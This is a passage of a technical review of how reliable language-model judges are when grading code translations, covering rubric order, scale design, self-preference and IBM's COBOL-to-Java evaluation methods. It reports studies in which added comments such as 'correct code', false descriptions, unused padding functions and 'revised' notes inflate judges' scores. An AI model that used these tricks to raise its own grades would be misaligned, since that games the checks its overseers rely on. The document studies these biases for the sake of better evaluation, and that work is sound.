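Even so, no layout was clearly better. GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.57 with the standard prompt and between 0.56 and 0.59 with the new orders and labels. Reversing the levels changed about a quarter of its scores but barely changed its overall accuracy, so reporting only correlations would hide these changes.

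Adding a scored example answer to the prompt had a more predictable effect. When the example was labelled with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give other answers that same score. A team that adds one example of a "typical 3" to a translation prompt could therefore get too many 3s.

### Why the order matters

A judge that picks one of five listed descriptions is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and language models often favour certain positions in a list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in six open models on four datasets. The models scored each item with ten orders of the rubric, in which every score appeared exactly twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would therefore choose each position 20% of the time.

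On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often, 28% of the time compared with 17% for the last. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. No single order therefore suits every judge. When the levels are listed from 1 to 5, favoring the last position raises the scores and favoring the first lowers them.

Xu and colleagues also compared the average score over the ten orders with the average of ten runs in the usual order. The highest-scoring of the four candidate answers differed between the two averages for 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. These figures probably overstate the effect of position, because ten runs of one order at temperature 0 mostly return the same whole number, so many candidates tie and the tie-breaking method can decide which one ranks first. GPT-OSS-120B showed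 almost no bias toward any position, yet its highest-scoring answer still changed for 21% to 38% of prompts.

If a prompt asks for several scores at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A translation prompt that asks for both consistency and readability, as Wang and colleagues' did, should therefore keep them in the same order throughout a project.

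### Turning the scale upside down

Kim and colleagues made a larger change by reversing the scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor. They then subtracted each reversed score from 6 to compare it with the scores on the normal scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should give an answer it considers excellent a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed one.

They also ran the normal prompt twice, which separates the effect of the reversal from ordinary randomness. These are results for six of the judges on the news summaries:

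| Judge | Same score when the prompt is repeated | Same score when the scale is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% |

Reversing the scale reduced Gemma-4-31B's consistency by 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 4. The two were similarly consistent on the reversed scale, but Gemma had started higher because it almost always gives the same score when nothing changes. It was the most repeatable judge and also among those most affected by the meaning of the numbers.

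For two of the seven judges, reversal also changed which of the four systems on BiGGen Bench had the highest average score.

### How much applies to code translation

These three experiments mostly used stories, summaries and chatbot answers. They all included MT-Bench, which has some coding questions, but none tested translated code. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a prompt that grades code translations.

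The basic mechanism probably carries over, because a fidelity prompt also lists five descriptions and asks for one number, but the effect may be smaller. For six of Kim and colleagues' seven judges, reversal had the least effect on scores for whether a summary was consistent with its source, and more on scores for coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that scores are steadier when judges can check something against a supplied text. A judge can check a translation against its source program, but this helps less in deciding whether a difference in structure is "minor" or "noticeable".

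### Five points, ten or a hundred

A longer scale allows finer distinctions, but the extra numbers may not mean much. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, none of them about code, and everyone could use fractions. The researchers then compared the average human score with the average model score:

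| Scale | ICC, absolute agreement | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

When the researchers tested two of the models at four temperatures, 0–5 did better than 0–10 in all eight combinations. Its advantage over 0–100 is less certain, since 0–100 did as well or better in three of the eight. The best scale also varied by task. On MT-Bench, 0–10 was best, with an ICC of 0.570 compared with 0.517 for 0–5, but each benchmark supplied only 25 items.

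Scores on different scales aren't interchangeable. After rescaling, the same model's scores on the three scales had an average ICC of 0.95 on a test of toxic language but only 0.74 on MT-Bench. So we can't treat an 8 out of 10 in one study of translations as a 4 out of 5 in another.

The study didn't test a 1-to-5 scale, which has one fewer level than 0–5 and usually allows only whole numbers. Xu and colleagues tested rubrics with 2, 3, 5 and 9 levels, and for five of their six judges the position preference was weakest with 3 or 5. In F2STrans, five labels worked better than two labels or more than five. Together, these results make five levels a reasonable choice.

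### When the scores crowd together

Judge models often use only part of the scale. In Li, Dou and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5 with the standard prompt, while GPT-4o and Mistral Small tended to give a 4.

Other judges avoid both ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet grade 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. The correct scores were spread almost evenly from 0 to 5, but the models often gave a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to those that deserved a 5. GPT-5 was within one point of the correct score 92% of the time, a figure that hides this problem because it counts those errors as accurate. Adding 30 scored examples to GPT-5's prompt, five for each level, didn't fix it.

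With code, scores can crowd at the lower end. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, the programs that were already sound or could be repaired had a true average of 2.9, but the judges' averages ranged from 1.4 to 2.4. Whether scores are too high or too low evidently depends on the judge, the task and the rubric, so it isn't safe to assume that every judge is too generous.

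Translators are harder to compare when scores crowd together. If translator X produces 50 translations that deserve a 4 and 50 that deserve a 5, while translator Y produces 10 that deserve a 4 and 90 that deserve a 5, their true averages are 4.5 and 4.9. A judge that gives every translation the same score rates the translators as tied. If the judge instead halves the differences between translations while its random errors stay the same size, a team needs four times as many translations to detect the same gap.

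Random variation between runs is less of a problem for an average over many translations, because it largely cancels out. If repeated scores for one translation have a standard deviation of 0.7, the average of 100 translations varies by only about 0.07 from run to run. A judge's bias toward 4s or toward the last option in a list doesn't cancel out.

Even small random variation matters when the translators' scores are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, repeated GPT-4o mini's judgments ten times on 200 examples per task. The remaining uncertainty was about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, so the researchers recommend treating the ranking as broad tiers.

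### What the remedies achieve

Several studies tested ways to make scores steadier or more accurate. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) gives the clearest figures on averaging repeated runs. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 plans for a space mission five times each.

| Remedy | Cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 instead of 1 (*The Coin Flip Judge?*) | none | changed verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini |
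| Average of five runs (*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*) | 5 times | ICC between runs rose from 0.75 to 0.94 |
| Average over ten rubric orders (Xu and colleagues) | 10 times | correlation with human scores rose by 0.02 to 0.08 in 8 of 12 tests, with no clear change in the other 4 |
| Average of normal and reversed scales (Kim and colleagues) | 2 times | Kendall correlation with human scores rose by up to 0.04 in 13 of 14 tests |
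| Letters or Roman numerals (Li, Dou and colleagues) | none | small gains for some judges, losses for others |
| Model answer worth 5 (Li, Dou and colleagues) | writing the answer | among the highest correlations with human scores |

The gain from averaging runs follows a standard formula. If one run has a reliability of r, the average of k runs has

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.748 and k = 5, the formula gives 0.937, the same value the space-mission study measured. Three runs would be enough to reach 0.90. But the formula measures only how consistent the judge's scores are, not whether they are right.

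Running the judge with different rubric orders helps more than repeating the same order. Xu and colleagues found that ten runs with the same order at temperature 0 achieved only 8% of the improvement from ten different orders. Three different orders achieved 70% and five achieved 87%, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For most judges, three shuffled versions of the rubric are therefore a better use of money than ten runs of the same prompt.

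Changing the wording had a smaller effect. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect on its position preference. Including two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third.

The benefit of reversing the scale is doubtful. Kim and colleagues mainly compared the average of one normal and one reversed run with a single run, so some of the gain may come simply from averaging two scores. When they compared it with two runs in the same direction, which take the same amount of computation, mixing directions had no consistent advantage. It didn't clearly beat both two normal runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 tests.

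Averaging scores over several runs can also recover differences that are lost when each score is a whole number. When Xu and colleagues averaged Qwen3.5-9B's scores for stories, their correlation with human ratings rose from 0.22 at temperature 0 to 0.31 at higher temperatures. The model's position preference didn't shrink, so the gain came from finer scores. The other five judges didn't improve in this way. For a translation judge that nearly always gives a 4, averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, could recover these differences in one run.

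## What besides fidelity moves the score?

A comment, a variable name or the identity of the translator can change a judge's score even when the program does the same thing. Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove this bias. No published study seems to have measured these effects on translated code, so they have to be inferred from two 2026 studies of other coding tasks.

### Comments about the code

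Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested six superficial changes. They took 2,000 programs submitted to beginner programming contests, 200 correct and 200 incorrect in each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and removed all the comments. They then made one change at a time and asked judges whether each program solved the problem described in the prompt.

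Four of the changes were added comments. They called the program "correct code", said that an expert or a beginner had written it, or gave a false description of what it does. The other two changes replaced the variable names with random strings of 24 letters, or added a function that the program never uses. These are the results for two of the judges on Python:

| Change | GPT-4o: correct programs accepted | GPT-4o: wrong programs accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct programs accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong programs accepted |
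|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Written by an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Written by a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| False description | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

A comment with the words "correct code" made both judges more lenient towards all programs, but hardly changed how well they distinguished correct programs from wrong ones. GPT-4o's acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs were 48 percentage points apart without the comment and 43 points apart with it. If every translation in a batch had such a comment, their ranking might barely change, but more faulty ones would pass a fixed threshold. If only one of two translators added such comments, it would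 have an unfair advantage.

Claiming that an expert wrote the code had little effect, shifting the results by less than 6 points for each of the six general-purpose judges in every language. Each figure covers only 200 programs, so a shift of 1 or 2 points means little. False descriptions did the most damage to correct programs, and GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. In one example, the judge repeated the false description in its reasoning and used it to justify rejecting the program.

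Small models could be much easier to mislead. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 10% of the wrong Java programs when they had no added comment and 41% when the comment "correct code" was at the top. But larger models weren't always harder to mislead, since false descriptions affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini. All the judges date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

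Language models often add comments to the code they write, and these can affect the score. Version A of the integer example, which rounds some negative numbers wrongly, would probably score higher if it came with the comment "same result as the C version". An outdated comment copied from the source program can lower the score of a correct translation by making the code seem wrong.

A translation judge can check comments against the source program, which Moon and colleagues' judges didn't have. The researchers leave open whether reference code would reduce the biases. Having the source might not help with an outdated comment that appears in both programs.

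Comments can mislead human raters too. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports that, overall, comments did not help programmers judge whether a formal statement about a program's result was correct. With incomplete comments, programmers were less accurate than with exact comments and more confident than with no comments. A judge that agrees with human raters on commented code may therefore share some of their errors.

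### Names, rewriting and extra code

Random variable names make a program harder for people to read, but they usually made the judges in Moon and colleagues' study more favourable. In a further test of Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, one-letter random names lowered acceptance rates, while longer ones raised them, and the increase grew with name length.

They suggest that judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Alternatively, the judge may fail to follow the logic and so report fewer faults, real or imagined. In one of their examples, random names led the judge to reason incorrectly about the code.

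A translator normally replaces one meaningful name with another, such as "WS-CUST-NO" with "customerNumber", so these results are weak evidence of how ordinary renaming affects the score. Clear names could help the judge match the two programs, but new names could lower the score by a point if the rubric rewards similar style.

Renaming and other harmless edits seemed to have the opposite effect in Crupi and colleagues' test, where GPT-4-turbo accepted all of the original programs but rejected many of the edited ones. Since it had accepted every original, its verdicts could only get worse, and some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

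Idiomatic rewriting changes the code more than renaming does and would probably lower a fidelity score. Some of that loss is intended when the rubric rewards similar structure, as in F2STrans. The loss is a bias if the judge treats unfamiliar structure as evidence that the program doesn't work. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) is about a similar bias in translation between human languages, where a judge may prefer text that mirrors the sentence structure of the source.

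Adding code that does nothing can raise a verdict too. A single unused function had no consistent effect across Moon and colleagues' judges, but more of them made Gemini 2.0 Flash steadily more generous to correct Python programs, and generally more generous to wrong ones:

| Unused functions added | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
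| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight unused functions made the programs more than five times as long. A translation padded with unneeded helper functions could get too high a score. In real translations, though, length is hard to separate from quality, because a longer program may handle more of the errors that the source program handles. A fair test has to add useless code to the same translation or compare translations that behave identically.

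### Notes attached to the code

*Bias in the Loop*, from April 2026, tested how adding notes about the code to the prompt affects judges' choices when the code itself stays the same. The judges had to pick the better of two answers to the same task, one correct and one wrong. The tasks were writing code, repairing code and predicting the expected output for a test. The researchers attached a favourable or irrelevant note to the first answer, whether or not it was correct, and a contrasting note to the second.

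These are the shares of correct choices on the code-writing task. In the "first" columns the main note describes the correct answer, and in the "second" columns it describes the wrong one. The paper doesn't give the GPT model's version. The researchers tested that model only with the correct answer first.

| Note on the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer second | Qwen3-4B, correct answer first | Qwen3-4B, correct answer second | GPT, correct answer first |
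|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% | 80.0% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% | 88.9% |
| Refined version | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% | 89.2% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 84.2% |
| Written by a well-known model | 66.1% | 38.7% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 82.5% |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 63.5% | 46.2% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
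| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% | 70.0% |

With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer more than 90% of the time, whichever answer was correct, despite an instruction in the prompt to be impartial. The note also made the model look more reliable, because the share of verdicts that stayed the same in a second run rose from 59% to 86%.

The GPT model was steadier but still moved by up to 10 points on this task. When it had to choose between two expected test outputs, the note naming a well-known model lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%, even though the note was attached to the correct answer.

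Labeling an answer long and detailed made all three judges less likely to choose it. Moon and colleagues got a different result for code that really was longer, so the label's effect on a judge doesn't show how length affects it.

The results for Qwen3-4B need some caution because the model gave a valid verdict in only 44% of cases, and the accuracy figures leave out the rest. All the results come from choosing between two answers, where a small preference can decide the verdict, so a 1-to-5 score for a single translation might move less.

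A note can still affect a score even if it doesn't change the most likely number. In one easy example, the confident-tone note on the wrong answer lowered the probability of the correct choice from 0.98 to 0.59, but the judge still chose correctly. A fidelity score calculated as a weighted average would reflect such a shift. Prompts that describe a translation as "revised" or "checked by the repair agent" could therefore raise its score, even if the revision fixed nothing.

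### When the translator is also the judge

Using one model to both translate and grade risks *self-preference*, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines as a model favouring its own outputs over those of other models and people. The model doesn't have to recognise the text as its own to favour it.

A model can overrate its own translation simply because it makes the same mistake when translating and when judging. Suppose it treats Python's "//" as rounding towards zero, as integer division does in C. It will write version A as a translator, then give it a 5 as a judge. Another model that interprets "//" correctly could catch the fault.

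The best recent evidence on code comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Twelve models wrote programs for 177 coding problems, then judged all the programs. For each of 5,685 tests, the judge predicted whether a program would pass, and the researchers compared its prediction with the real result.

To measure self-preference, researchers looked at tests that a program had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly said it would pass. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own programs by its average error rate on programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 5% of the other models' failures has a ratio of 2.

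| Judge | Correct verdicts, all programs | Ratio for its own programs | Ratio for other models in its family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 92% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

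GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had by far the highest ratio. Both can be true because a judge that rarely makes mistakes about other models' programs can have a high ratio without making many mistakes about its own. Even so, a team that uses GPT-5 to check GPT-5's translations would get somewhat less accuracy than it expects. Switching to gpt-oss-120B wouldn't solve the problem, since that model comes from the same family.

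In a separate test of instruction following, judges favoured their own answers much more when they compared two answers than when they scored each one alone, which is a reason to grade translations individually. We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' translation study whether GPT-4o favours its own work, because smaller coding models wrote all the translations.

### Bias or better work?

A judge may give its own translations higher scores because they are better. Suppose it gives them an average of 4.5 and another model's translations 4.0, while human experts give the two groups 4.4 and 3.9. The judge scores both groups 0.1 too high, but the experts find the same 0.5 gap, so it isn't favoring its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore recommends measuring self-preference by comparing the judge's score for each answer with a trusted score, not just comparing the judge's averages.

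*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) did this for mathematics, factual questions and code with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but those answers were often better. The harmful cases, in which a judge favoured its own wrong answer, were especially common on problems the judge was bad at solving. This fits the example of a model that misunderstands "//".

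Even with test results, GPT-5's ratio of 20.2 isn't conclusive, because a strong model's mistakes may be subtler and so harder for any judge to detect. To check for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so difficulty explains part of the 20.2 but probably not all of it.

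*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) finds weaker evidence for self-preference. It repeated the experiments of four earlier papers and compared the results with judgments that didn't involve the judge's own answers. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues' difficulty groups use the average accuracy of all the judges, so they may not fully capture where a particular judge is uncertain.

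Crupi and colleagues' comparison of human-written and model-written code can mislead. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the Java methods that people had written, while on average it overrated the methods from every language model. But the study included only human-written methods that passed the tests, so the only mistake GPT-4-turbo could make on them was to reject correct code. Many of the models' methods failed the tests, so it could also wrongly accept some of those.

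There may still be some bias against human code, since GPT-4-turbo rejected only 28% of all correct methods. But people had solved every problem in the set, while the models had probably solved mostly the easier ones, so the models' correct methods may have been easier to recognise. A team that uses a model to compare human and machine translations should compare scores for the same source programs, and separate the translations that work from those that don't.

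### What helps

Removing comments from the translation prevents them from influencing the judge. In Moon and colleagues' test on Python, GPT-4o's false acceptance rate differed by 12 points between code with the "correct code" comment and the same code without it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's differed by 15 points.

Comments can also contain useful information, such as a rounding rule that the code doesn't make obvious. Jiang and colleagues found that judges did better when they saw a model's full answer, including its comments and reasoning, than when they saw only part of it. A reasonable compromise is to remove comments when asking about behaviour and keep them when asking about readability. (In Python, a program that removes only lines starting with "#" will leave the descriptive text at the top of functions.)

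Replacing all variable names with neutral ones could lead the grader to accept more wrong code. GPT-4o accepted 45% of wrong Python programs with random variable names, compared with 37% with the original names.

Asking the judge to write tests first gave mixed results. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write tests from the problem description and then reason through the Python code without running it. The "correct code" comment now raised false acceptances by 7 points instead of 12, and a false description lowered the acceptance of correct programs by 3 points instead of 11. But overall accuracy on unaltered code fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, mostly because the judge rejected many more correct programs.

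Hiding the translator's name stops the name from affecting the score, but it doesn't remove self-preference. In *Bias in the Loop*, telling judges that an answer came from their own family made little difference on the code-writing task, so self-preference probably comes mainly from the code itself. Pombal and colleagues also asked nine open models whether they had written each program. The self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs the models recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. Models can still recognise their own code by its style when the name is hidden.

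Using a judge from another family deals with self-preference more directly, if that judge is accurate enough. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was almost as accurate as GPT-5 in this test, so it would be a sensible judge of GPT-5's programs. Gemma 3 27B showed almost no self-preference but was wrong on 23% of the tests, and those errors would probably do more harm than the bias it avoids.

A majority vote among five models from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20.2 to 4.2, and for Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 1.8 to 1.3. Some bias remained, partly because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The vote also requires five verdicts for every translation.

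It is less clear whether longer reasoning helps. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in self-preference when they varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but their estimates were imprecise and they tested instruction following, not code.

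## How can a judge be checked when there are few experts and no tests?

IBM uses a judge to assess its COBOL-to-Java translator because the translations are so hard to test. The translator takes one COBOL paragraph (a named block of code) at a time and turns it into one Java method, which can't run by itself. Developers would have to build a test environment for every method, or put all the methods together and run the whole program. Froimovich and colleagues point out that the whole program will seldom work. If it has ten paragraphs and each translation has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

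0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

as long as the errors are independent. And when the program fails, the test doesn't show which paragraph is to blame.

In July 2025 the translator wasn't yet good enough for tests of whole programs to be useful, and reading every translation by hand would have taken too much of the experts' time. The remaining option was to use a language model as the judge, but someone still had to check its grading.

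### Exact checks alongside a judge

IBM's evaluation system runs a set of small checkers on each translation as well as the judge:

| Checker | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Syntax | the output isn't empty or endlessly repetitive, parses as Java, and contains at least one statement that does something |
| Variables | the Java reads every variable that the COBOL reads, and writes every one that it writes |
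| Calls | every call to another COBOL paragraph has a matching Java call with the right parameters |
| Middleware | calls to databases and transaction systems match one to one, with the same parameters |

The middleware checker lists these calls in both programs and aligns the two lists with an algorithm first developed for comparing biological sequences. Unmatched COBOL calls are missing from the translation, and any unmatched Java calls were added during translation.

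The faults these checkers report are nearly always real, but the checkers detect only some kinds of fault. A translation can read and write all the right variables and still round a negative number the wrong way, as version A of the integer example does.

The judge looks at the whole translation but makes more mistakes. Froimovich and colleagues say the judge is generally less accurate than an expert, and that language models often lack sufficient knowledge of IBM's middleware, such as CICS, which handles transactions on mainframes.

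The checkers and the judge can complement each other, as they did on the customer-record program described earlier, where together they found all three deliberate faults. The checkers found the undeclared variable and the wrong memory-dump setting. The judge missed both, and its explanation described the line with the wrong setting as equivalent to the COBOL, but it found the wrong exception type, which the checkers had missed. This is one example that the researchers built themselves, so it doesn't show how often the combination catches every fault.

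The system also averages the judge's scores for each type of COBOL statement. In one report, translations of code containing ADD averaged 5.04 out of 7, while those containing CALL averaged 2. The researchers take this as a sign that the translator needs to improve on CALL. It could also mean that the judge doesn't understand CALL, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

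IBM checks the judge in two ways. One uses experts' scores and comments to correct the prompt, as described earlier. The other uses translations whose order of quality is known in advance and needs no experts.

### Putting three translations in order

Fandina and colleagues call this second method REFINE. For translation, it has four steps:

1. Three models of very different sizes translate the same piece of COBOL. The researchers used versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, and assumed that the larger models would do better.
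2. A filter removes the cases where this assumption seems to fail. Llama 3 405B scores each translation from 0 to 100 in both directions, as described earlier, and the researchers keep the three translations only if the average score never rises from the largest model to the smallest.
3. Each candidate judge scores the three translations from 1 to 7.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the better translation got a strictly higher score.

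The three translations make three pairs, so

alignment score = correctly ordered pairs / 3

averaged over all the pieces of COBOL. Suppose a judge gives the translations 6, 6 and 2, from best to worst. It ranks the first above the third and the second above the third, but ties the first two. Two of the three pairs are correct, and the score is 0.67.

A tie counts as a failure because otherwise a judge that gave every translation a 6 would get a perfect result. This rule also means that a judge that uses only two different scores can't get more than 0.67, even if it separates working code from broken code without a mistake, because at least two of the three translations must tie. A judge that picked its scores at random from 1 to 7 would get about 0.43, so a result of 0.5 is only slightly better than chance.

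The researchers started with 241 pieces of COBOL from the product's test suite. The filter removed 67 of them and left 174. They then tried 12 judge configurations, pairing each of six models with each of the two seven-point prompts described earlier.

Llama 3.2 3B failed the test, as the researchers expected. It may also have been grading its own work, because the middle translation came from a Llama 3 model of the same size. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, a model specialised for code, also did surprisingly badly. Several other configurations were too close to tell apart.

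Both models also did badly at judging summaries of COBOL programs, but only the small Llama model failed at judging COBOL written from instructions. A team therefore can't pick a judge by its reputation for coding, and a judge that fails on one task may be fine on another.

Fandina and colleagues report that REFINE helped IBM find judges with alignment scores above 0.9 on some coding tasks, up from below 0.7. IBM's model-training teams use the chosen judges when deciding whether to release a model.

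### Who checks the filter?

The filter is itself an LLM judge, so any mistake it makes goes into the answer key. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model produces neat Java with a hidden rounding fault, and the 3-billion-parameter model produces clumsy Java that works. If the filter misses the fault, it will confirm that the first translation is better. A candidate judge that detects the fault and correctly prefers the second will then lose points.

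The filter's model, Llama 3 405B, is also one of the six candidates. Its prompt and scale were different in each role, but it will probably miss the same kinds of fault in both. Its alignment score therefore partly measures how well it agrees with itself. The researchers describe the filter as roughly ten times as sensitive as the candidates, but they don't report a test of this, and a 100-point scale doesn't help a model detect a fault.

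*LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025), another IBM paper from the same month, calls this arrangement "tempting but flawed" because if one language model checks another, somebody then has to check the second one. Farchi, Froimovich and Ziv worked on both *LaajMeter* and REFINE.

The filter and the alignment score also treat ties differently. The filter keeps a set of translations with scores of 80, 80 and 30, but a judge that agrees that the first two look equally good and gives the set 6, 6 and 2 gets an alignment score of only 0.67. The error in that case is in the assumption that a larger model always produces a better translation.

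A filter from a model family that isn't among the candidates would reduce the overlap. Running even a small share of the translations would be better, because it would show how often the filter ranks them in the wrong order.

### Wide gaps make weak judges look good

A model with 1 billion parameters often writes Java that doesn't parse or leaves COBOL commands in the code, so a judge can rank its translation last without understanding what the program does. The test would be much harder if all three translations came from strong models and one contained a single wrong comparison.

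Amram and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation based on code translation. They invented ten judges and 41 translators, with each translator half a point better on average than the one before on a scale from 0 to 30. The best judge scored unreliably on 8 of the 100 inputs and the worst on 80. They then counted how often each judge gave the better of two translators at least as high a score as the worse one.

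| Average gap between the two translators | Best judge | Third-best judge | Worst judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64.8% | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| 2 points | 83.2% | 79.7% | 67.5% |
| 5 points | 94.4% | 92.2% | 79.9% |

A result of 80% can come from a good judge comparing similar translators or from the worst judge comparing very different ones. The percentage is therefore of little use for assessing the judge without an estimate of the gap in quality between the translators. A significance test on the average scores was even less useful for telling the judges apart, because all ten detected the better translator once the gap was 1.5 points.

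Fandina and colleagues designed REFINE with this problem in mind, so that it could be repeated with smaller and smaller gaps between quality levels, and they did this for COBOL summaries. In the first round, the filter's scores for neighbouring levels differed by about 12 and 18 points out of 100. In the second, the gaps were about 7 and 13 points, and the three best judges from the first round did noticeably worse. For translation, they report only one round and don't give the gaps, so the result is good evidence against the judges that failed but weak evidence for the ones that passed.

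Amram and colleagues prefer another measure, Kendall's correlation between a judge's scores for two translators on the same inputs. They reason that a difficult input should lower both scores, and that a noisy judge will weaken this pattern. In the simulation, the best judge reached 0.79 and the worst 0.48 at the smallest gap, and the figures changed little as the gap grew. The researchers suggest 0.70 as a pass mark.

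Outside the simulation, a judge could get a perfect correlation on that measure while ignoring the Java. If it scored only how difficult the COBOL looked, it would give both translators the same scores. The measure might be useful as a check for noise, but it can't show that a judge reads the translation.

### A correct order doesn't give the scores a meaning

Suppose three translations all fail to run. One judge gives them 7, 6 and 5, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. Both judges get an alignment score of 1.0 if they ranked the translations in the right order. On IBM's scale, a 6 or a 7 means the Java behaves like the COBOL, so the first judge has wrongly accepted two broken programs.

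IBM mainly wanted to know whether a new version of its translator was better than the last one, and for that a judge needs to rank translations in the right order. But a developer deciding whether to accept one translation needs to know how many translations with that score work. REFINE can't show this, because nobody in the experiment checked which of the 174 sets of translations worked.

### Twenty-five programs and seven experts

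Experts can say what a score should be, but IBM sometimes has very few expert scores. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) propose SparseAlign, a method for this situation, in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*. They tested it on explanations of COBOL programs, not on translations.

Six models each explained the same 25 programs. Seven experts divided the programs among themselves and scored the explanations from 1 to 7. Only one expert scored each explanation, so the usual comparison between experts was impossible. But the same expert normally scored all six explanations of a program, so a strict expert didn't put any one model at a disadvantage.

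SparseAlign first ranks the models by their average expert score. If two averages are less than about 0.23 points apart, it orders those models by a vote in which each expert's weight depends on how many programs they scored. Two models had the same average, 5.08, and the vote went 0.56 to 0.44. One expert had scored 10 of the 25 programs and so supplied 0.40 of the winning 0.56.

The method then compares the judge's results with those of the experts. The rank error is the share of model pairs that the judge puts in a different order, with less weight for pairs on which the experts were almost evenly split. The score error is the average distance between the judge's mean score for a model and the experts' mean score, as a share of the scale. The published results give the two errors equal weight:

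alignment = 1 − (rank error + score error) / 2

The researchers tested two real judges and, for comparison, two artificial ones. The first artificial judge gave random scores, and the second copied the experts' scores but changed 10% of them by one point.

| Judge | Alignment | Rank error | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' scores, slightly altered | 0.866 | 0.211 | 0.058 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
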